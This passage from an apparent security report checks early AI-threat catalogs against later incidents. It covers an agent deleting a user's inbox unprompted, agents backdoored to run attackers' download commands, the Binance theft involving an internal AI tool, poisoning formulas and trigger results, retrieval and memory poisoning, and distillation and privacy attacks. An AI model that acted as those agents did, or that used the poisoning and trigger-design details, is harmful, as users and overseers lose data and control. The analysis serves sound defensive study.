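The Threat Matrix could easily have taken the missing idea from ATT&CK, which already had columns for privilege escalation (gaining more permissions) and lateral movement (getting from one system to another). In the current ATLAS data file, MITRE dates privilege escalation to October 25, 2023 and lateral movement to October 27, 2025. The delay makes sense if the maintainers saw the model as the intruder's goal, since a stolen or fooled classifier rarely gives an intruder a way into the company's other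 computers. MITRE still defines exfiltration in ATLAS as stealing AI artifacts or other information about the AI system, although an agent can also leak a company's payroll records.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the largest known theft involving a victim's own AI tool. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026) summarize the company's report on how the hackers got in.

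| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet engineer's computer with a tampered developer tool | None |
| September | Gave a second engineer a coding test containing malware after fake job interviews | None |
| October 20 | Took control of two wallet developers' systems from a compromised computer | They used an internal Binance AI tool |
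| October 29 | Ran a malicious script against the wallet-signing service with stolen credentials | None |

Binance caught the June infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who the engineer's colleagues were. For the September interviews, they invented a company with a chief executive who appeared on a video call.

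In the final step, the attackers moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then turned to other currencies. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers didn't need the keys if they could get the signing service to approve their transfers. That resembles Hardy's compiler, but impersonation describes it better because the attackers were using a real developer's credentials.

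The AI tool's contribution on October 20 is much less clear. Neither news account identifies the tool, explains how it helped or says whether it was built on an LLM. If it ran with only the compromised engineer's permissions, it may have saved the attackers some work without giving them new access. If it could reach computers that the engineer could not, it was a confused deputy and gave the attackers more access than the stolen laptop alone.

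Later remarks by Yi He, Binance's co-CEO, support the second possibility but don't settle it. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would now restrict employees to the information their jobs require. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that Yi He tentatively linked the theft to overly broad access granted while Binance was introducing internal AI tools, but that investigators had not established the final technical cause. Neither report makes clear whether the excessive permissions belonged to employees, to the tool or to both.

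Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. He said the other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, and that "none of it required a model." He added that running the coding test on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterward, would have defeated that part of the attack.

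Segal called this the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI tools. The question had already come up on a smaller scale in August 2025, when malware in compromised versions of Nx, a software development tool, instructed AI coding agents on developers' machines to look for files worth stealing.

A company's AI tool helped the intruders move through its network, and the theft is probably a case of tool abuse. But it would be wrong to attribute $6.3 billion in losses to tool abuse, because the AI tool was involved in only one of the four stages, and attackers who had already compromised two engineers in five months might well have found another way to reach the wallet developers.

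### OWASP's exploit round-up

OWASP's round-up for January 1 to April 11, 2026, which the news site Claw Times summarizes, describes eight incidents. It is a useful sample of what security specialists now associate with agents, but it mixes attacks with accidents and research findings. In one case, an agent running in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, deleted the contents of a user's inbox without an attacker's involvement. This is close to the side effects on Microsoft's 2019 list. In another, Meta's internal agent exposed data because of a permissions or configuration failure.

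Two cases with real attackers show how loosely people use the term "tool misuse." In the first, between late December 2025 and January 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and write exploits against Mexican government agencies. They exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP files the case under excessive agency and tool misuse, among other headings. But Claude was following its users' instructions, so it was not a confused deputy. The AI automated part of the intrusion, but the attackers reached the data through weaknesses in the agencies' own systems, so a government that used no AI could have suffered the same attack.

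The second case involved Flowise, a program for building LLM applications and agents. Attackers exploited CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in the settings that connect an agent to outside tools, to run their own code on the server. This was an ordinary software bug that they could exploit without manipulating a model's output. An agent's permissions still matter in such an attack, because a server that runs agents often stores the credentials for the services they use, and an intruder who controls the server can take those credentials.

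The round-up therefore adds little evidence that criminals use the three-step chain. Its clearest example is GrafanaGhost, a way to extract data through indirect injection into the AI features of Grafana, a program that monitors computer systems. Claw Times describes it as a path that someone found, and names no victim. Together with EchoLeak, it suggests that researchers are still well ahead of criminals in tricking agents. Criminals have so far found it easier to take over the computer that an agent runs on, or to give orders to their own agent.

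### Separate lists for agents

The current catalogs cover tool abuse in detail. MITRE added an ATLAS entry on invoking an LLM's tools in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services. Two years later, MITRE added lateral movement to ATLAS and noted that agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. The Binance attackers used the internal AI tool one week less than a year after that addition. If excessive permissions did help them, MITRE had identified the danger in advance, but years after the 2021 catalogs.

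OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its first three entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege, which closely match the stages of the chain. The list also covers planted memories and threats that a single chatbot doesn't face, such as insecure communication between agents.

Excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in OWASP's main LLM list in 2026. The 2025 edition traces it to functions or permissions beyond what the task needs, or to too much freedom to act without approval. This makes it a design flaw, whereas most entries in the early catalogs describe something an attacker does. Its higher ranking is therefore weak evidence that attacks became more common. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the entry rose because most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when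 the list began, while agents had become the norm by 2026.

Specialists disagree about how tightly to restrict agents. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, argues that permissions can be predictable even when a model isn't. Hayes says that a fooled agent that can reach only one record has "turned a breach into a log entry." Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, worries that restrictions will also prevent AI systems from finding and repairing their own security gaps. Maccherone argues that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance because the agent generates it afresh each time, so companies should invest in detecting failures quickly and learning from them.

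Maccherone is right that nobody can review every action beforehand. But Hayes's permission limits apply to whatever an agent tries, so nobody has to predict what it will do. The Binance theft is also evidence against relying on fast feedback. The first wallets lost their XRP in four minutes, and The Korea Times reports that unauthorized transfers continued for nearly four hours, partly because Binance had to build new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorizations.

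### What a 2021 catalog could have included

Nobody writing in 2021 could have described today's agents in detail, because ChatGPT did not exist and there was no large market for LLMs that could send email or run code. According to Steve Wilson, the risks on OWASP's first LLM list were still purely theoretical in 2023.

The general problem was easier to foresee, because millions of people already owned devices that acted on a model's output. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated voice commands that phones recognized but people could not understand. The following year, a Burger King television advertisement included a question about the Whopper that triggered viewers' Google Home speakers to read aloud from Wikipedia. Microsoft's catalog used altered speech as an example of a perturbation attack, but it described the harm as a wrong transcription and did not cover what a voice assistant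 might then do with its owner's accounts.

A 2021 catalog could reasonably have included a short entry telling developers to list the permissions behind every action a model can trigger, and to assume that an attacker will choose the action. The reasoning was already in Hardy's paper, and voice assistants were an existing example. The Berryville entries on overconfidence and error propagation cover tool abuse only loosely, so it does not count toward strict recall.

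## Data poisoning and backdoors: listed early, seen mostly in another form

Unlike jailbreaks, prompt injection and tool abuse, data poisoning changes the model's parameters during training, so the damage is present before customers use the model. All the main catalogs listed poisoning, and most also described backdoors or something close to them.

### Two optimizations, one inside the other

A poisoner can't set the model's parameters directly and has to work out which additions to the training data will make the developer's own search for them end somewhere harmful. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write the attacker's problem as

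maximize over D_p: W(D′, θ*), where θ* minimizes L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

Here D is the genuine training data, D_p is the attacker's additions and L is the loss the developer minimizes. W is the loss the attacker wants to raise, measured on clean examples D′. The algorithm starts with some fake records, adjusts each one in the direction that raises W, retrains the model and repeats until the attack stops improving.

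In targeted poisoning, W counts only the model's errors on particular examples, such as one company's invoices. In indiscriminate poisoning, it counts errors on everything, and the attacker aims to make the model useless. Biggio and Roli make the same distinction but use the terms error-specific and error-generic.

A backdoor adds a trigger t, such as an odd phrase. For ordinary inputs x, the attacker wants

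f(x + t) = the attacker's chosen output, and f(x) = the normal output

A backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, and the developer's tests almost never contain the trigger, so the backdoor stays hidden. In Microsoft's entry on backdoors, the attacker is a dishonest company that the victim has hired to train a model. An LLM developer also has to worry about strangers, since anyone can post text on the web that ends up in the training data.

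### Forty fake patients

Microsoft's example of poisoning comes from Jagielski and colleagues, who added fake records at a rate of 8% and changed the predicted doses of the anti-clotting drug warfarin by 75.06% for half of patients. They used a public dataset of 5,700 patients to train simple linear models that predict the dose from age, genes, other medicines and similar facts. Each experiment used 1,400 records, a third of them for training, so 8% is about 40 fake patients.

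The attack was indiscriminate. Siva Kumar and colleagues label it black-box, although the attacker knew the training data in the main experiments. The discrepancy matters little, because Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only a substitute dataset, and on the warfarin data that attack caused slightly more error than the one using the real training data.

They also found a good defense, which fits the model repeatedly, each time ignoring the training records with the largest errors. It usually kept the final error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. This works when the fake patients' records lie far from the line that fits the real ones, but a false sentence on a web page may not stand out in a similar way.

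The warfarin example transfers badly to LLMs mainly because of its 8% poisoning rate. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 8% of that is about 21 billion tokens. An engineer relying on this example in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that no outsider would ever manage to poison an LLM.

### Did Tay and VirusTotal involve poisoning?

The evidence that real attackers poison models came mostly from two incidents. The *Case Studies Page* reports that Tay learned its abuse from Twitter users. If that is right, the incident fits the definition of poisoning exactly.

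Press reports in 2016 also described a simpler trick. Users could tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would post whatever came next. Repeating a sentence on request involves no learning, so this part of the episode looks more like the direct prompt injections used against the remote-work bot in 2022. Microsoft blamed a vulnerability in its apology but did not describe it, so outsiders can't tell how many of the offensive posts came from learning. The deciding evidence of learning would be abusive replies to people who had said nothing abusive. The episode was probably a mixture of poisoning and misuse.

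The VirusTotal case is weaker because there is no evidence that the incident changed any model. Jagielski and colleagues had pointed out in 2018, more than two years before the Threat Matrix listed the incident, that attackers could use the platform to submit data of their choice to security models.

The uploaded files contained the same text strings, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. A classifier that had never trained on them might well have labeled them as ransomware, because they were edited copies of real ransomware. Showing poisoning would require testing a vendor's model on different files before and after it trained on the uploaded ones. The case study reports no such test, so although the uploader contaminated a shared pool of data, it is unknown whether this poisoned a model.

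### From $60 to 250 documents

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways an attacker could do that.

One poisoning attack exploits expired web addresses. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M contain captions and links to images, and each user downloads the images later. Some links point to expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different images. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, another large dataset. In a simulation on LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Both datasets pair images with captions, so the $60 figure does not apply to poisoning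 a chatbot.

Their other attack matters more for LLMs because it uses Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on official snapshots of the site, and the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit a page just before the program copies it. The false text stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way.

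It was still unclear how much poisoned data an attack on an LLM requires. Earlier research had expressed the amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the model with 260 billion training tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the next study.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several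 hundred random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. It was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack still worked. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean data.

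Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, and for Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This is the opposite of what the warfarin example suggested. Larger training sets give an attacker more places to plant text, while the amount of planted text an attack needs stays about the same. But the study tested simple behaviors, chiefly producing gibberish and switching from English to German, and its largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the long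 first stage of training on web text, survives a realistic version of the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Does a backdoor reach the finished product?

Two groups studied that question in 2026, using smaller models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that type commands on a user's computer. They planted text in the pretraining data that linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program, then put the models through three stages of clean training.

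The backdoor survived, and with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The trigger was a folder name containing "anthropic", which could appear naturally on the computers of people at that company, so the attacker would not have to plant anything there. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, the figure was only 10.5%.

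Planted documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, produced the 92.7% result, while imitation chat transcripts that showed an assistant issuing the command reached only 3.2%. This is a problem for defenders because a false sentence in a technical note is much harder to filter for than a transcript.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether planted text would reach the training data at all. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and estimated the chance of success for a random page as

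P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(crawler keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

They measured these as 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, though software can post the comments. The 0.13% estimate is probably too high, since it treats every page with a detected comment section as open and moderators would delete many of the comments. Graf and colleagues replaced comments in saved copies of pages and posted nothing on the live web.

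They also found that having an LLM rewrite web text before training, as some developers now do, removed the gibberish that Souly's attack depends on. But about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

| Study | Largest model | Poison | Planted behavior | Effect after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested in a realistic pipeline |
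| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | Running an attacker's command | 92.7% or 10.5% of requests, depending on the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | The same, with the rare trigger | 1.4% of requests, in a single training run |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Favoring one company over its rival | Larger models kept less of the effect |

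The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues found that a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of its planted preference after instruction training, whereas one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The planted behaviors differ enough to explain this. Later training contains no examples that contradict a hidden command, but it can weaken a general preference for one carmaker because that preference affects many ordinary answers. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion parameters, so the trend in leading commercial models is unknown.

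The 92.7% result took about 2,000 times as many documents as Souly's 250. With 2,500 documents the effect was barely present, and Hu and colleagues ran that test only once. The evidence shows that 250 documents can teach a raw model a simple behavior, and that a much larger number can teach a small agent a dangerous one. It does not support the claim that 250 web pages can make a commercial agent run malware.

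### Would anyone notice?

Indiscriminate poisoning should be the easiest to spot, since the whole model gets worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models, one clean and one poisoned, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are fitted numbers that change with model size and training time. If training responded smoothly to a little poison, a would normally be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but influential examples in the data.

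The method shows why detection is hard in practice. A company that trains one large model at great expense has no version trained on clean data to compare it with. It would find the model slightly worse than expected and might blame the training settings.

Backdoors are even harder to detect. Hu and colleagues built poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On similar tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would have found nothing wrong.

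An attacker who wants money has to use the backdoor eventually, and using it leaves evidence. A command that downloads an unfamiliar program will appear in the computer's logs, and Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. Even so, investigators would probably suspect prompt injection first, because it produces the same symptom and has a much shorter history to trace. Finding a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would be a separate, laborious task.

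Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks through expired domains by checking for sites whose owners and images had both changed since a dataset's release. In one dataset they found a single match, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. These results are decent evidence about one route into image datasets up to 2022, but this kind of search can't detect false text in an LLM's training data.

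MITRE's July 2026 ratings support the catalogs less than they appear to. MITRE rates training data poisoning Realized, but a case like VirusTotal could have earned that rating. It rates poisoned models only Demonstrated, even though its definition includes models trained on poisoned data. It also rates the use of a backdoor trigger only Demonstrated, and applies that entry only to predictive systems. The ratings suggest that attackers have contaminated data, but that the cases in which a model learned the wrong thing and then misbehaved come from researchers.

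### Writing for the model to read

A simpler way to make a chatbot repeat a falsehood is to publish a page that it is likely to find when it searches. Many assistants search the web or a company's files before answering and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The planted page may contain instructions, which makes it an indirect prompt injection, or it may contain only lies.

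Some assistants also keep notes about the user, called memory, which the application adds to later prompts. An attacker who inserts a false note can influence conversations for weeks.

| Where the planted text goes | Do the parameters change? | When it takes effect | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | After the next training run | Retrain, or train further and hope |
| Search results or company files | No | As soon as the search finds it | Delete or block the page |
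| The assistant's memory | No | In the user's next conversation | Delete the note |

People often call all of these poisoning, including MITRE in the entries on RAG and memory it added in March and September 2025, but they are very different tasks for an attacker. Someone who poisons training data has to wait months, can't test the attack on the real model and doesn't know whether a filter has removed the text. With a page planted for retrieval, the attacker can ask the chatbot a question the same afternoon and rewrite the page if the attack fails.

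#### Propaganda for chatbots

The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in many languages. Few people read these sites, so in early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that they were meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

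*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reports a much lower rate, with only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeating disinformation. Another figure, 8%, is the share of answers that referred to the network's sites, mostly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered. Part of the gap probably arises because NewsGuard's tests include leading questions and requests from a user who wants to spread the claim, which make a bad answer more likely.

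Both results are compatible with ordinary retrieval. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has evidently found the page in a search. When it repeats a claim without searching, the claim may have come from Pravda pages in the training data, or from any of the other places where Russian state media publish. Nobody outside the AI companies can easily tell which source was responsible. The network's intent is also inferred, since a network trying to climb Google's rankings would publish in much the same way.

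If Alyukov and colleagues are right about gaps in coverage, a chatbot that finds only one obscure source for a claim should give the claim little weight or respond that there isn't enough evidence. Removing propaganda from the training data would not solve the problem, because the chatbot would still find it when searching the web.

#### Planted memories

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to plant memories in their website visitors' AI assistants. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's site opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found dozens of these prompts from 31 companies.

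The businesses wanted customers, so this is closer to sleazy marketing than to crime, but it still meets the definition of a malicious incident because they meant to gain by secretly changing how someone else's assistant behaves. The prompts are evidence of attempts, but it is much less clear how many assistants saved the note or whether any later gave worse advice because of it. MITRE still rated memory poisoning as Demonstrated in July 2026, five months after Microsoft's report, and gave RAG poisoning the same rating.

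As with Tay, a planted memory lets one conversation affect later ones. But it normally affects only one person, whereas Tay's users could make the bot worse for everybody. A planted memory is therefore less damaging and less likely to make the news.

### Training data, backdoors and retrieved content

Training data poisoning counts as **not yet realized**. The catalogs described the mechanism clearly, and an engineer who read them would have known to ask where the training text came from. But there is no well-documented case of a deployed LLM misbehaving because an attacker planted text in its training data, though the Pravda network may turn out to be one. The verdict is also less certain here than for optimized jailbreaks, because a company can search its logs for gibberish prompts but has no equally simple way to search for poisoned text.

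Backdoors are also **not yet realized**. Microsoft's entry correctly described the hidden trigger and explained why ordinary testing would miss it. An engineer following the entry would have checked outside contractors, but later research suggests that backdoors could also come from public web pages. Tampered model files are a separate route.

Planting content for a model to retrieve or remember, which attackers have actively done, is **covered loosely** in the early catalogs. Microsoft's poisoning entry doesn't fit because it requires contamination of the training phase. The Berryville group's broad category of input manipulation does fit, but an engineer would have taken it to mean altered images or odd queries. The group's warning about systems that keep learning while in use is closer to planted memories, because it would have led a careful reader to ask what lasting changes a stranger's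 input could make.

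## Stealing models and private data

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model. In membership inference, model inversion and recovery of training text, the attacker learns about its training data. The early catalogs covered all four attacks in some form, and all four can work through ordinary queries, without breaking into the developer's systems. Only extraction has become a major problem for companies that run LLMs.

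### From a credit model to translation services

Extraction is easiest with logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability p. An attacker can run this calculation backward:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k + b

The attacker chooses the features x and sees p, so each query gives one equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. With k features, k + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for w and b and copy the model exactly.

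*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used this method against commercial services that sold predictions from customers' models. Microsoft's example of model stealing, the credit-risk model copied with 1,150 queries, was a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of simple questions. To copy a tree, the attacker changes one feature at a time until the model's output changes, which reveals the cutoff used in each question.

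A large neural network has far too many parameters for either method, so the attacker settles for a model that behaves similarly. In 2020 Wallace, Stern and Song did this to commercial translation services. The *Case Studies Page* gives the steps:

1. They read published research to find datasets and model designs like those the services used.
2. They sent sentences to the public services and saved the translations.
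3. They trained their own model on these sentence pairs.
4. They developed misleading inputs against the copy and used them on the real services.

The copies scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The researchers did not need to know any of the originals' parameters to make the copies.

### Distillation by the million

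For LLMs, this kind of copying is called distillation. A developer sends prompts x to a strong "teacher" model, collects its replies y and trains a "student" model to minimize

the average of −log p_student(y | x)

which makes the student more likely to reply as the teacher did. As Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains, AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when competitors do it covertly to its model Claude. It does not sell Claude in China, and it accuses Chinese labs of getting access through resellers that run networks of fake accounts.

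Anthropic's February post accused three labs. In a June letter to US lawmakers, the company accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave higher counts and more names.

| Accused company | Accusation | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fake accounts |
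|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given |
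| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together. The number of accounts for June comes from *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). It works out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day over 45 days. Many paying customers exceed that, so a limit on queries per customer would have done little. In September, Anthropic described a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That averages about 850 per account, which is much easier to notice.

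According to Anthropic, some of the accused labs collected Claude's answers to real users' prompts. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept copies for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. MiniMax got conversations from a reselling service it ran through a shell company. SenseTime bought transcripts that resellers had saved, a method that can let a lab distill a model without querying it.

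The counts measure traffic, not how much ability was stolen. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up text Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering on its training systems.

### What the accused companies replied

Outsiders can't inspect the logs behind these accusations. Anthropic based its claims about the February campaigns on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

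Others have made accusations similar to Anthropic's. Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) mentions an earlier OpenAI memo warning US lawmakers about DeepSeek, and Lawfare notes that Google reported similar campaigns that February. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names six companies, including StepFun, which is not in Anthropic's reports, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

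The advisory gets some dates wrong, however. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and notes that R1 came out in early 2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but even then the stated period is wrong.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang (2026) when they published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic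 accused three months after the article.

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of drawing on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, who joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, so the gap was about five weeks. That is too short to build a leading model from scratch, but it could be enough to add Fable's answers to the last stage of training.

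Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation. The September advisory repeated the accusation, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, published the same month, mentions neither Fable nor K3.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. US companies may well have done so, but that doesn't address the fake accounts. Many Chinese models are free to download, often under licenses that allow distillation, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid it.

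Large-scale harvesting of Claude's answers almost certainly happened. How much it contributed to any particular Chinese model is far less certain.

### Is distillation what the catalogs described?

Siva Kumar and colleagues described an attacker who recreates a model through legitimate queries, so that the new model functions the same as the original. Distillation uses the same method, but the new model does not have to match the original in every respect. Alibaba already had capable models and, if Anthropic is right, wanted to improve them at coding and reasoning, which did not require copying Claude's mistakes.

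The *Case Studies Page* reserves "extraction" for copies that closely match the original and calls weaker ones "replication". Most distillation would be replication under these definitions. MITRE's current entry on extraction is broader and covers any attacker who trains a separate model on the target's outputs to mimic it.

Model extraction counts as an attack that the catalogs named in advance. An engineer who read Microsoft's entry in 2021 would have correctly looked for customers who were collecting answers systematically. According to the advisory, the campaigns began in late 2024 at the earliest, about five years after the catalogs named the attack. The catalogs did not prepare that engineer for an attacker using 25,000 accounts, or for one who buys the answers from somebody else.

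### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference starts with a record the attacker already has. A model usually predicts text it has trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen, so the attacker measures its loss on the record x, which has n tokens:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | the tokens before x_i)

The attacker guesses that x was in the training data if L(x) < τ, where τ is a threshold chosen by testing texts known to be in or out of that data.

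Suppose τ = 1 and the model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The loss, using natural logarithms, is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.92 + 0.11)/4, or about 0.48, so the attacker guesses that the text was in the training data. For a text with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the loss is about 1.45, so the attacker guesses that it was not.

Some texts, such as common proverbs, are easy to predict, so a more careful attacker also measures the loss under a second model that did not train on the record. If that loss is also about 0.48, the low loss under the first model is not evidence that the record was in its training data.

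The test can be damaging when simply being in a model's training data is sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Siva Kumar and colleagues explained this poorly. In their example, researchers predicted a patient's main procedure from details such as age and hospital, but the model under attack was built to make that prediction. The researchers' actual attack was to work out whose records had been used to train it.

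Membership inference barely works on LLMs. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several versions on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and most did little better than guessing. They attributed this to the size of the training sets, since a model trained only about once on an enormous amount of text has little chance to memorize any one passage. Membership is also hard to define for text, because an article may be missing from the training data while pages that quote it are included.

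A weak test is almost useless for finding rare cases. Suppose a test flags 60% of the records that were in the training data and 40% of those that weren't. If an attacker has 1,000 records and 100 of them were in the training data, the test flags 60 of those 100 and 360 of the other 900, so only one flag in seven is correct.

### Rebuilding a private feature

In model inversion, the attacker works backward from a model's output to something private about a person. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) did this with a model that sets doses of warfarin, the same drug that later supplied Microsoft's poisoning example. Their attacker knows a patient's dose and ordinary facts such as age, and wants the patient's genetic variant v. The attacker tries each possible variant in the model and keeps the one that maximizes

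P(v) × P(dose | known facts, v)

where P(v) is how common the variant is.

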